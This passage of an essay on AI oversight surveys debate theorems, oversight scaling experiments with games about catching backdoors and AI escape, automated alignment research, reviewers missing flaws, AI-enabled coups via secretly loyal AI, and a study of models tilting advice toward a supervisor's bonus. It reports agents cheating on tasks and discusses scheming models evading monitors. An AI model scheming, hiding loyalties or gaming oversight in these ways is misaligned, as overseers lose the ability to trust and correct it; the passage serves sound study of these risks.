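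Arguments with a high ρ take a lot of computation to judge. If the debate goes *d* levels deep, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d* + 1). With three levels, that is 1/256 for ρ = 4 but 1/10,000 for ρ = 10, and the estimator must be accurate enough to detect so small a difference. The computation it needs also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The procedure rejects correct arguments that are too unstable, which is safe but wastes good work. It is poorly suited to ordinary mathematical proofs, because one bad step can invalidate them.

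Even when the conditions hold, the protection is only an average over many questions, and it assumes that training brings both AIs close to their best strategies. A system that lied once, about something that mattered, could still have a high average. Human judgement also has to be reliable on the small pieces of evidence at the bottom. The theorem's history shows how hard this kind of work is to check. An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem faulty, and three researchers who became co-authors found and fixed the error.

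### Weaker judges over stronger systems

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove theorems about idealised players, whereas Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested actual language models in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. The models played four games in which a guard tries to catch or stop a misbehaving opponent, and each model was rated separately as guard and as opponent.

They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two players' ratings in a game differ by *d* points, the stronger player wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a 400-point gap means about ten wins for every loss. Their main result, however, uses the gap in general ability, which they measured by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The same gap in general ability can give a large advantage in one game and a small one in another.

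| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one hidden enemy by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would score 50 percent, while random play almost never wins the other games. All four figures are extrapolated from lines that the researchers fitted to the models' results, and they already assume the best number of oversight steps.

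Many plans for supervising superintelligence depend on oversight in steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, and if that goes well, the stronger model becomes the trusted checker of the next. Every step has to succeed, so if each of ten independent steps worked 95 percent of the time, all ten would work only about 60 percent of the time. Shorter steps make each check easier but add more of them. Engels and colleagues calculate that in some games where the checker has the advantage over an opponent of equal ability, using the best number of steps raises the checker's chance of success from roughly 5 percent to roughly 95 percent. When the opponent has the advantage, extra steps do not seem to help.

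In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, guards improved faster than their opponents as general ability increased, which is encouraging. In Backdoor Code, the opponents improved faster, although the stronger models were mainly better at writing working backdoors, not at hiding them.

The rates are poor forecasts for real systems and could be too high or too low. The researchers told the models to deceive instead of training them to, and role-playing an escape is much easier than escaping. The hidden functions were often obvious to humans. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and nobody ran the whole chain of steps. The study does help identify which quantities matter, including how often people have to repeat the process. If each round carried a 1 percent chance of permanent loss of control, the total chance would reach about 50 percent after 69 rounds.

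### What a proof checker settles

In mathematics, a computer can often check reasoning that no person can follow. Lean, the system that OpenAI uses, is a programming language for writing out a theorem and every step of its proof. The computer then confirms that each step follows from the ones before it. This works regardless of the argument's length or the author's honesty, so people don't have to follow the proof themselves.

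OpenAI tested the value of this on a large scale on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they covered 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs.

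Corrections began within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two relied on it, and revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats the company's statement that an internal audit caught the error, while Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Most of the results lack Lean proofs, and these are the ones that concern him.

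Even when a Lean proof exists, people still have to confirm that it proves the right theorem. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had solved the first part of the Yang-Mills problem, which asks whether a set of equations used throughout particle physics is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists accepted the result on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that they did so by checking that the formal version, about a million lines of code, matched the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. Their acceptance therefore depends on comparing the formal statement with the original problem and trusting the computer to check the proof.

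People can also mistake a check of the formal proof for a check of the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The new proof passed the computer's check, but that is no evidence for the original argument.

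Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. That would be harmless for the theorem, but a mismatch would matter more if an AI wrote both a formal safety argument and the explanation of it that a company's leaders read.

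People have understood some of the October results better than others. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the day after the release, that apparently almost none of the proofs had been understood by anyone yet. One of them settles the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard even to solve approximately, and has a Lean certificate. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper unreadable "without AI help" and used GPT-6 Astra to collect claims scattered through it. Experts did work through the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and one of them called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Some of these experts were number theorists whose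 own techniques the proof used, so their success in understanding it may not carry over to results built on ideas that are new to everyone.

Experts also have limited time. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Weaker AI is not yet an obvious substitute for experts. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release and got a response that dismissed at least one of the prominent results as "a serious hallucination". The model may have caught a real error, or it may have failed to follow the work of a stronger system. A reader who cannot follow the proof has no way to tell which.

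### Whether checking stays easier than producing

An optimist could reply that people need not match a superintelligence to supervise it, because checking is easier than producing, and that trusted AI can extend human checking one step at a time. Recent mathematics supports this reply. OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to develop the Navier-Stokes solution and 17 hours to formalise and verify it. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, independent mathematicians reported the next day that several proof checkers had accepted it. People could confirm the result long before they understood it. They may understand it later, since Alpöge said in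 his announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he expects others to simplify the argument massively.

But these successes depended on having a precise statement to prove. Mathematicians agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis means long before any AI tackled it. Nobody has stated as precisely what it would mean for a superintelligence to be safe. A company could ask for a proof that a program never does harm, but somebody would first have to define harm and describe the world in which the program acts. If either were wrong, the proof could be valid and the program could still do harm. The same limit applies to the confinement methods based on formal proof that Kulveit exempts from his criticism of control.

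The general claim that checking is easier than producing is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares how hard the two tasks are for the same mind. If checking a design takes a thousandth of the effort of producing it, and an AI puts a million times more effort into the design than any human team could, then checking it still takes a thousand times more effort than the team can manage. A dishonest producer can also present the work in a form that hides the flaw, as with obfuscated arguments. The claim is most secure when the checker can require a format that makes mistakes easy to find, such as Lean.

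Trusted AI could supply the missing effort by checking in steps, but each system must be able to detect the faults that matter in the next one. If the third system in a chain has a fault that the second could not detect, it will still go on to check the fourth. Multiplying the success rates of the separate steps, as in the 60 percent example, assumes that failures are independent. But systems with similar training may well share blind spots, and a scheming system would have a reason to approve its successor. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependencies between real steps could make errors grow or shrink, and their data cannot show which.

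Breaking reasoning into steps helps least when the only real way to check a conclusion is to act on it. People often handle such cases by starting small, as when doctors try a new drug on a few patients before giving it to millions. Developers can likewise test a plan for aligning superintelligence on weaker systems. The result carries over only if the stronger system behaves as the weaker ones did, even when it has enough power that nobody can shut it down. No small trial can safely reproduce that condition. Trusted AI might help by finding parts of the plan that people can test, but somebody would still have to decide whether the rest is small enough to risk.

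## Whether controlled AI can make its successors safe

Advocates of control hope that once developers can stop near-human systems from doing harm, those systems will do the research that makes later ones safe. They do not expect people to supervise a superintelligence unaided. If the plan works, control reduces the risk from later systems as well as early ones, which is the best answer to the objection that it addresses only a small share of the danger.

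For the hand-over to work, the AI has to produce useful safety research, and people have to recognise which parts of it are right. The developer then has to adopt those parts, even when they are expensive or imply that nobody should build the next system. All of this has to happen before somebody builds that system anyway. Control helps most with getting useful research from the AI. It does much less to expose honest mistakes, and it gives the developer no extra time and no reason to adopt the research.

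### The case for handing over the research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sets out the favourable case. His target is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and people might manage it while having no idea how to align a superintelligence directly. The AI could then help them work that out.

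Carlsmith also expects that any AI capable of taking over would be capable of top-level alignment research, partly because it would eventually face the alignment problem itself. Somebody would therefore probably have such an AI for at least a while before a takeover. The difficulty is getting the research from it safely.

He is most optimistic about research that people can score with a number, such as how often a model lies in a set of tests. He is fairly optimistic about research that resembles ordinary science, where people keep correcting their ideas through experiments. He worries more about what he calls conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. This includes overall safety strategies and theories of what an agent is, and humanity has a poor record of settling such questions.

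Carlsmith's plan is to automate the experimental work first and use it to improve how people evaluate the rest. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and see whether readers who missed the errors find them with AI help. Thousands of such experiments might show which oversight methods to trust on questions without known answers. Carlsmith thinks the plan has a real chance but finds it plausible that it will fail because people evaluate the research badly, because the AIs scheme, or because developers devote too little time and money to it.

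Wentworth doubts that people can train an AI to do research that they cannot judge themselves. Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, answers that trainers need to recognise when an AI is improving its beliefs, for instance by responding sensibly to evidence and identifying important uncertainties, but do not need to know the right conclusions. They would grade it on questions they have no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. To test whether this way of reasoning carries over to research, they could withhold training data from after 2020 and see whether the AI rediscovers the main results of several fields.

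Clymer concedes that this fails if the AI is already scheming, or if it wants approval more than truth. A commenter on the post objected that good behaviour on the test may not carry over to original research, because the AI can tell such research apart from work that people know how to grade unless developers severely restrict what it knows.

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that future AI will differ in type from present models and will scheme unless somebody makes a conceptual breakthrough. If he is right, Clymer's plan cannot start, and the breakthrough would probably require the kind of research that Carlsmith considers hardest to evaluate. But Carlsmith finds it plausible that the first AIs able to do top-level alignment research will not scheme, at least if they arrive soon and resemble the models of 2025.

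If they do scheme, developers could still try to get research from them while keeping them under control. Carlsmith calls this quite scary and would want it to be temporary. He would limit it to work that people can check very thoroughly, and use the results to rule out scheming in later systems. A schemer might also hold back its best ideas, and reviewers can't solve that problem by rejecting bad work.

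### What reviewers let through

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 alignment proposals and 10 percent of them are right. If reviewers accept 90 percent of the right proposals and 30 percent of the flawed ones, they accept 90 right proposals and 270 flawed ones, so only 25 percent of the accepted proposals are right. If they instead accept only 3 percent of the flawed proposals, 27 flawed ones get through, and about 77 percent of the accepted proposals are right.

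In general, if a share *p* of proposals is right, and reviewers accept right ones at rate *a* and flawed ones at rate *b*, the share of accepted proposals that are right is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). Here, accepting every right proposal would raise that share only from 25 to 27 percent. Better proposals would help much more. If half of them were right, 75 percent of the accepted ones would be right, even with the original lax review.

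Control can improve these numbers by preventing sabotage, which would otherwise add flaws designed to escape notice. Unintentional flaws can also be hard to spot. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect training on human approval to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. If reviewers in the example therefore accepted 60 percent of flawed proposals, only 14 percent of the accepted ones would be right.

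Adding reviewers helps if they make different mistakes. If three independent reviewers, each as lax as the original ones, all had to agree, 75 percent of accepted proposals would be right, but the reviewers would also reject about a quarter of the good ones. If all three made exactly the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 25 percent, and three copies of one AI model would probably be closer to this case. Even 77 percent would be frighteningly low for a plan that nobody can test before relying on it.

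### Two experiments with the same model

In the summer of 2026, two groups gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 very different research tasks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) picked ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy and making claims a source does not support. For each fault, five AI agents worked in parallel to invent training methods to reduce it in a small open model. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. The agents worked for up to 48 hours and read one another's results as they went.

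A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score). A method that raised a model from 60 to 80 out of 100 would score 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve all of them to score above zero. They also disqualified methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

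For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. Gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, since the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The methods reduced the faults but did not eliminate them. In two single-run comparisons on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed about 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

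The part of the study closest to the hand-over used one Anthropic model to improve a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best reached 65 percent on an automated audit of the model's behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. This is encouraging, but the two models are nearly equal in capability, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit used to measure its success. Monitoring also found cheating in 2.4 percent of the 1,601 attempts in the main study, although none of the reported results came from cheating.

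Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Opus 4.8 questions that had no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked for a way to detect when a model's data have changed since training. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power and full web access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

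They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well, repairing their own computing environments and running hundreds of experiments with very little human help. Their research judgement was much worse. They started with reasonable hypotheses, dropped them after small, weak tests, and never started over, although both had more than half of their model budget left at the end. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failings.

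The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents' own reviewer never recommended accepting the flawed work in fifteen rounds, but Kirgis and colleagues cannot say whether it would have accepted good work. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

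Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Developers have released stronger models since, so the result does not show what the best systems of late 2026 can do. Still, the same model outdid experienced researchers' first ideas when it could check its progress against a score, but did poor research when it had to judge for itself what counted as progress. The tasks differed in other ways too, but the contrast is what Carlsmith's division of research would predict.

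### Problems without a test

Chen and colleagues titled the Anthropic blog post about their experiment *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The limit matters because agents can reduce a fault by trial and error only if somebody has already identified it and built a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues note that some dangerous faults may have no benchmark because they are new, or because they seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. Others may show up only during tasks that last for days, where each trial is slow and expensive.

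A larger difficulty is that no benchmark measures whether the next system is scheming, which is what developers most need to know. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe the final product of automated alignment research as an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the system is not scheming. Because a direct test would be too dangerous, developers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or signs of deception inside the model. They then have to judge how much the substitutes reveal, with no known correct answers to check that judgement against.

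Combining the evidence is another such judgement. Suppose five tests would each miss a scheming AI 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all five miss it once in 100,000 cases. If all five depend on one assumption, and that assumption is false 10 percent of the time, they could all miss it once in ten. An assessment that treated the tests as independent could then understate the chance of a miss by a factor of 10,000, even if every test were run honestly and competently. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make this problem worse, partly because it may produce more studies than anyone can examine for hidden connections.

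Human research contains such errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. The delay did little harm in physics, but a similar delay would be disastrous for the laboratory in Wentworth's story. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish an overconfident assessment from a failure to find any solution. When developers find no solution, they at least know that they have failed. This argument doesn't require the AI to be scheming, so control would not remove the problem.

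Carlsmith could answer that research that can't be tested now may become testable. Researchers have since run experiments on ideas about deceptive AI that were once purely theoretical, and large amounts of automated research could speed up that process. Chen and colleagues make this more plausible by showing that AI can already do much of the work once a test exists. Somebody would still have to judge whether a new test measures the right thing, and Kirgis and colleagues found their agents weakest at judgements of that sort.

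### Adoption and the time available

Good research also helps only if a developer is willing to use it. The training methods in the experiment by Chen and colleagues would be easy to adopt, because they are inexpensive and do little harm to a model's general abilities. A developer would find it much harder to accept a finding that nobody knows how to make the next system safe. Carlsmith thinks automated research could be valuable for producing such evidence, even where it cannot solve the problem. OpenAI gave up one release when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but giving up superintelligence for years would be a far greater sacrifice.

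The most serious objection is that AI may speed up capabilities research, which makes systems more powerful, at least as much as it speeds up alignment research. Suppose, for illustration, that at human speed aligning a superintelligence would take ten more years and building one would take five. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, alignment takes a year and superintelligence takes six months, so the dangerous system still arrives with half the alignment work undone. For alignment to finish first in this example, AI would have to speed it up more than twice as much as it speeds up capabilities.

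The opposite may happen, because capabilities research has more numbers to optimise and a company can usually try again after a failed training run. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback is harder to obtain. But Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need much less computing power, and that poor evaluation slows capabilities research too. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues saw would hold back both fields wherever progress depends on open-ended research, but they do not know how much of frontier development depends on it.

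Commenters on Clymer's post disagreed about how much AI could speed up safety work. One thought that AIs able to do week-long machine-learning tasks, but without interesting ideas of their own, could plausibly make it five to ten times faster if they were cheap and quick enough. Another replied that this would require such tasks to make up more than 90 percent of the work, and doubted that they do. If AI does a share *f* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the work goes 1/(1 − *f*) times faster, which is ten times at 90 percent but only twice at 50 percent. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of alignment work is deep thinking that AI cannot yet do.

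The companies report rapid growth in the research that AI does for them. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still intervened in more than half of the intern's successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The experiments suggest that AI should do well on well-defined tasks, and capabilities research has many of them.

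Advocates of control reply that companies should combine it with restraint by not building vastly superintelligent AI for as long as weaker, controlled systems can solve the critical problems. Under the invented numbers, alignment without AI's help finishes first only if capabilities research stops for at least five years. With AI working ten times faster, a six-month stop is enough, provided that safety work continues throughout. Carlsmith similarly argues that automating alignment research relieves some of the pressure for restraint but leaves restraint extremely important. The length of the stop depends heavily on how much alignment work remains. If alignment needed fifty years of human work instead of ten, the stop would have to last four and a half years even with AI's help.

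Leading developers began to call for a slower pace in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, and President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

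*Path to Astra* recounts that OpenAI had already paused some training of its latest models that summer, but only for two weeks. Evaluators inside a company could show whether its safety research is keeping up with its models. If the research is falling behind, a company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to build the dangerous system first. A pause long enough to matter would therefore need the agreement of those rivals, and probably of their governments.

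## Seizing power with AI that obeys a few people

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters. Controlling the AI would not prevent such a coup, because the AI would be obeying the group, as the dictator's AI general does in Carlsmith's example. The danger depends on what human supporters have contributed to past coups and how much of that AI could replace.

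### Why coups have needed many people

A ruler depends on soldiers, officials and workers to arrest protesters, collect taxes and run the power stations, and any of them can refuse. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, the AI strategy researcher Tom Davidson gives the example of a military coup in Ghana, after which so many parts of society were unhappy with how the soldiers governed that the soldiers handed power to a more democratic government.

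Davidson distinguishes military coups, in which officers use troops to replace the government abruptly, from executive coups. In an executive coup, a leader already in office removes the checks on their power one by one, for instance by filling the courts with loyalists. His clearest example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades and had become authoritarian by 2020. He thinks mature democracies are robust against military coups but noticeably less so against executive ones.

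A coup can succeed with very few soldiers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, mentions that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. The political scientist Naunihal Singh offers an explanation in *Seizing power*, based on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He models a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). On this view, the stronger or more popular side may lose, because officers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so each acts on a guess about what the others will do.

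This produces two stable outcomes. If every officer expects the rest to defend the government, they all defend it, even if most of them dislike it. If they all expect the coup to succeed, they go along with it and it succeeds. To shift these expectations, plotters often seize the main radio station and announce that the army is behind them. If nobody contradicts them, the claim becomes more believable.

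*#Reviewing Seizing Power*, in The Strategy Bridge, questions whether expectations matter as much as Singh thinks. In one of Singh's own cases, the coup failed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters, which suggests that loyalty mattered more than messaging. On either account, the outcome depended on the choices of ordinary officers.

A leader whose automated forces obeyed only one person would not have to win over soldiers who are each guessing what the others will do. Reliable obedience could also make coups harder, because machines built to defend the constitution would not switch sides after a radio broadcast. The outcome would depend more on what a few people decided when they designed the machines than on what thousands of people decide on the day of the coup.

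### How many workers AI could supply

Forethought is concerned with AI that surpasses top human experts in fields useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It estimates how many copies of such AI a single project could run by 2030, to show how much labour they could provide.

The estimate assumes that AI will by then use each computer operation as efficiently as the human brain uses its own, and that each copy thinks at human speed. The brain might perform 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. The report's range implies a project that can run about 10^23 operations per second, enough for 10 billion copies if the low figure for the brain is right and 1 million if the high one is. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours in a year, while the average American worker does about 1,800, so one copy could work as many hours as nearly five people. The project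 would therefore have the equivalent of about 5 million to 50 billion human workers.

For comparison, research and development worldwide employs the equivalent of about 20 million full-time workers. The low end of the estimate is a quarter of that number, and the high end is 2,500 times as large.

The range reflects only uncertainty about the brain, and the estimate could be wrong in other ways. If AI in 2030 needed a hundred times as much computation as a brain to do the same work, the range would fall to between 50,000 and 500 million workers. A project could also make its copies ten times faster, but it could then run only a tenth as many. These workers do only mental work, and a coup might also need machines that can guard a building. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 after mass production, but concedes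 that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all physical tasks.

### Three ways to do without supporters

Forethought identifies three developments that would make coups easier. They can occur separately or together.

| Risk factor | Who acts | What the AI does | Human check that disappears | Capability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one leader | A head of state, military commander or company chief | Carries out the leader's orders in place of soldiers, officials or engineers | Staff who refuse improper orders | AI and robots able to replace those staff, deployed widely |
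| Secret loyalty | Most likely an executive at a leading AI company | Appears to serve the institution that uses it while serving the executive | Colleagues and buyers who would notice and object | AI able to do AI research with little human help |
| Exclusive access | A few executives or senior officials | Designs weapons, breaks into military systems or plans political strategy | Opponents with comparable abilities, and employees who could expose the plan | AI well ahead of both human experts and rival AI |

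Open loyalty could come about without anyone planning a coup. A company's managers might reject ethical limits on its AI engineers because the limits slow the work. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and has a legitimate reason to want military AI to follow orders. A war or other emergency would leave less time to object. Forethought does not think AI systems will be slavishly loyal by default, since there will also be pressure to make them follow laws and ethical norms. But laws, orders and norms often conflict, and designers may find it hard to specify what an AI should do in those cases.

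A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI, to advance one actor's interests. Forethought judged in 2025 that it would be very difficult to put one into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, because this took a lot of technical work by people who might object. Automated research would remove the need for those people. An executive could order the AIs doing the company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation would then help build the one after it. An army that bought AI several generations later might test it carefully and still be too late, because the company's AI would have become secretly loyal years earlier.

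Exclusive access to the most capable AI would be dangerous even if governments and armies never automated anything. A group with far better AI than everyone else could use it to break into other people's systems or develop weapons. The report predicts that the number of leading projects will shrink, partly because the cost of developing the most advanced models grows about 2.5 times a year. Automated research could also turn a small lead into a large one. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that software improvements alone will produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. In that case, a company four months ahead would have roughly the advantage that ChatGPT had over GPT-2, an early language model.

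Some trends make exclusive access less likely. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, which helps followers catch up. More groups are also training near-frontier models, and rivals may steal models. Forethought considers these forces weaker than those that favour exclusive access, but the case for expecting exclusive access depends heavily on that judgement and on research speeding up as much as Davidson thinks it might.

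Many employees of AI companies can use models with few safety restrictions because their work requires it. If AI takes over that work, their company has less reason to give them access, and a few executives could end up directing the whole automated workforce.

### From an unclear order to a permanent regime

In one scenario from Forethought's report, which doesn't require anyone involved to be planning a coup, tension rises between two countries. Military officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace human soldiers and are under great pressure to deploy them before the rival does. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must be able to give the robots orders. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first if the two conflict.

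Suppose the legislature later votes to remove the head of state, and he orders the robots to shut it down. Human soldiers in an established democracy would very likely refuse. Davidson stresses in the AXRP interview that American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too. The robots have two conflicting instructions, and in some circumstances they obey the head of state.

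Davidson suggests that a coup could succeed with the obedience of only 10 percent of a robot force if the other 90 percent default to doing nothing in a constitutional crisis. The obedient robots would take the key buildings, and the remaining human commanders, seeing no opposition, would conclude that the coup had succeeded. If the designers had instead told the 90 percent to protect the legislature, the same 10 percent would face a force nine times its size. In this case, a prudent-sounding rule that tells AI to stay out of political disputes would help whoever moved first.

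Once in power, the new regime is less vulnerable than earlier ones. If civil servants resign or workers strike, AI systems take over their jobs. The leader can even replace the allies who helped him. Unlike the Ghanaian soldiers, this regime might not need the rest of society to keep the country running.

Even then, a coup in one country would not be an existential catastrophe unless the regime's power became global and permanent. Forethought argues that rapid AI progress might let the leading country dominate every other, and that rulers could use AI to preserve and pursue their goals far into the future. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that human dictators die, while an AI-run government might keep a dictator's values in force permanently. But it also says that a group that took over one institution may still be far from making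 all the important decisions about the future. Other states could resist, and the regime could collapse before its power became permanent.

The show notes for The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Davidson, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, give an estimated 10 percent chance of AI-enabled coups over the next 30 years. If that were right and a third of such coups led to permanent global rule, they would contribute about 3 percentage points to existential risk. That would be a substantial share of the risk of catastrophe without AI takeover that Greenblatt's figures imply, but the 10 percent estimate is very uncertain and the one-third is a pure guess.

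### An experiment on loyalty to a supervisor

In the military scenario, a leader demands obedience, but an AI might also favour the person it reports to without being asked. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, November 2026) tested this by asking eight models from eight companies for investment advice at a fictional firm, which produced 5,757 usable answers.

The firm's chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if annual operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials, projected income was $9.84 million, so the bonus was safe. In the other half it was $9.77 million, but cutting a research programme or a marketing campaign would save enough to reach the target. The models received the same facts about the investment whether they reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Two sentences in their instructions established whom they reported to, and the request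 named the same recipient. All the models were instructed to be objective and to consider long-term value.

So and Imas measured what share of the budget each model recommended cutting. When the bonus was at stake, the recommended cut rose by 8.1 percentage points for models reporting to the chief executive, 3.5 points for those reporting to the board and 4.3 points for those reporting to the auditor. Some increase may be a reasonable response to disappointing income, whoever the AI works for. Subtracting the auditor figure is meant to remove that part, which leaves an effect of 3.8 points from reporting to the chief executive.

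This main result is weak. If reporting to the chief executive made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6.5 percent of the time, which misses the usual 5 percent standard even on a one-sided test. Comparing the chief executive with the board and auditor together gives a gap of 4.2 points, which meets that standard. A third kind of decision, an equipment purchase that did not count against operating income, showed no effect under any supervisor, which suggests that the models were responding to the bonus target itself.

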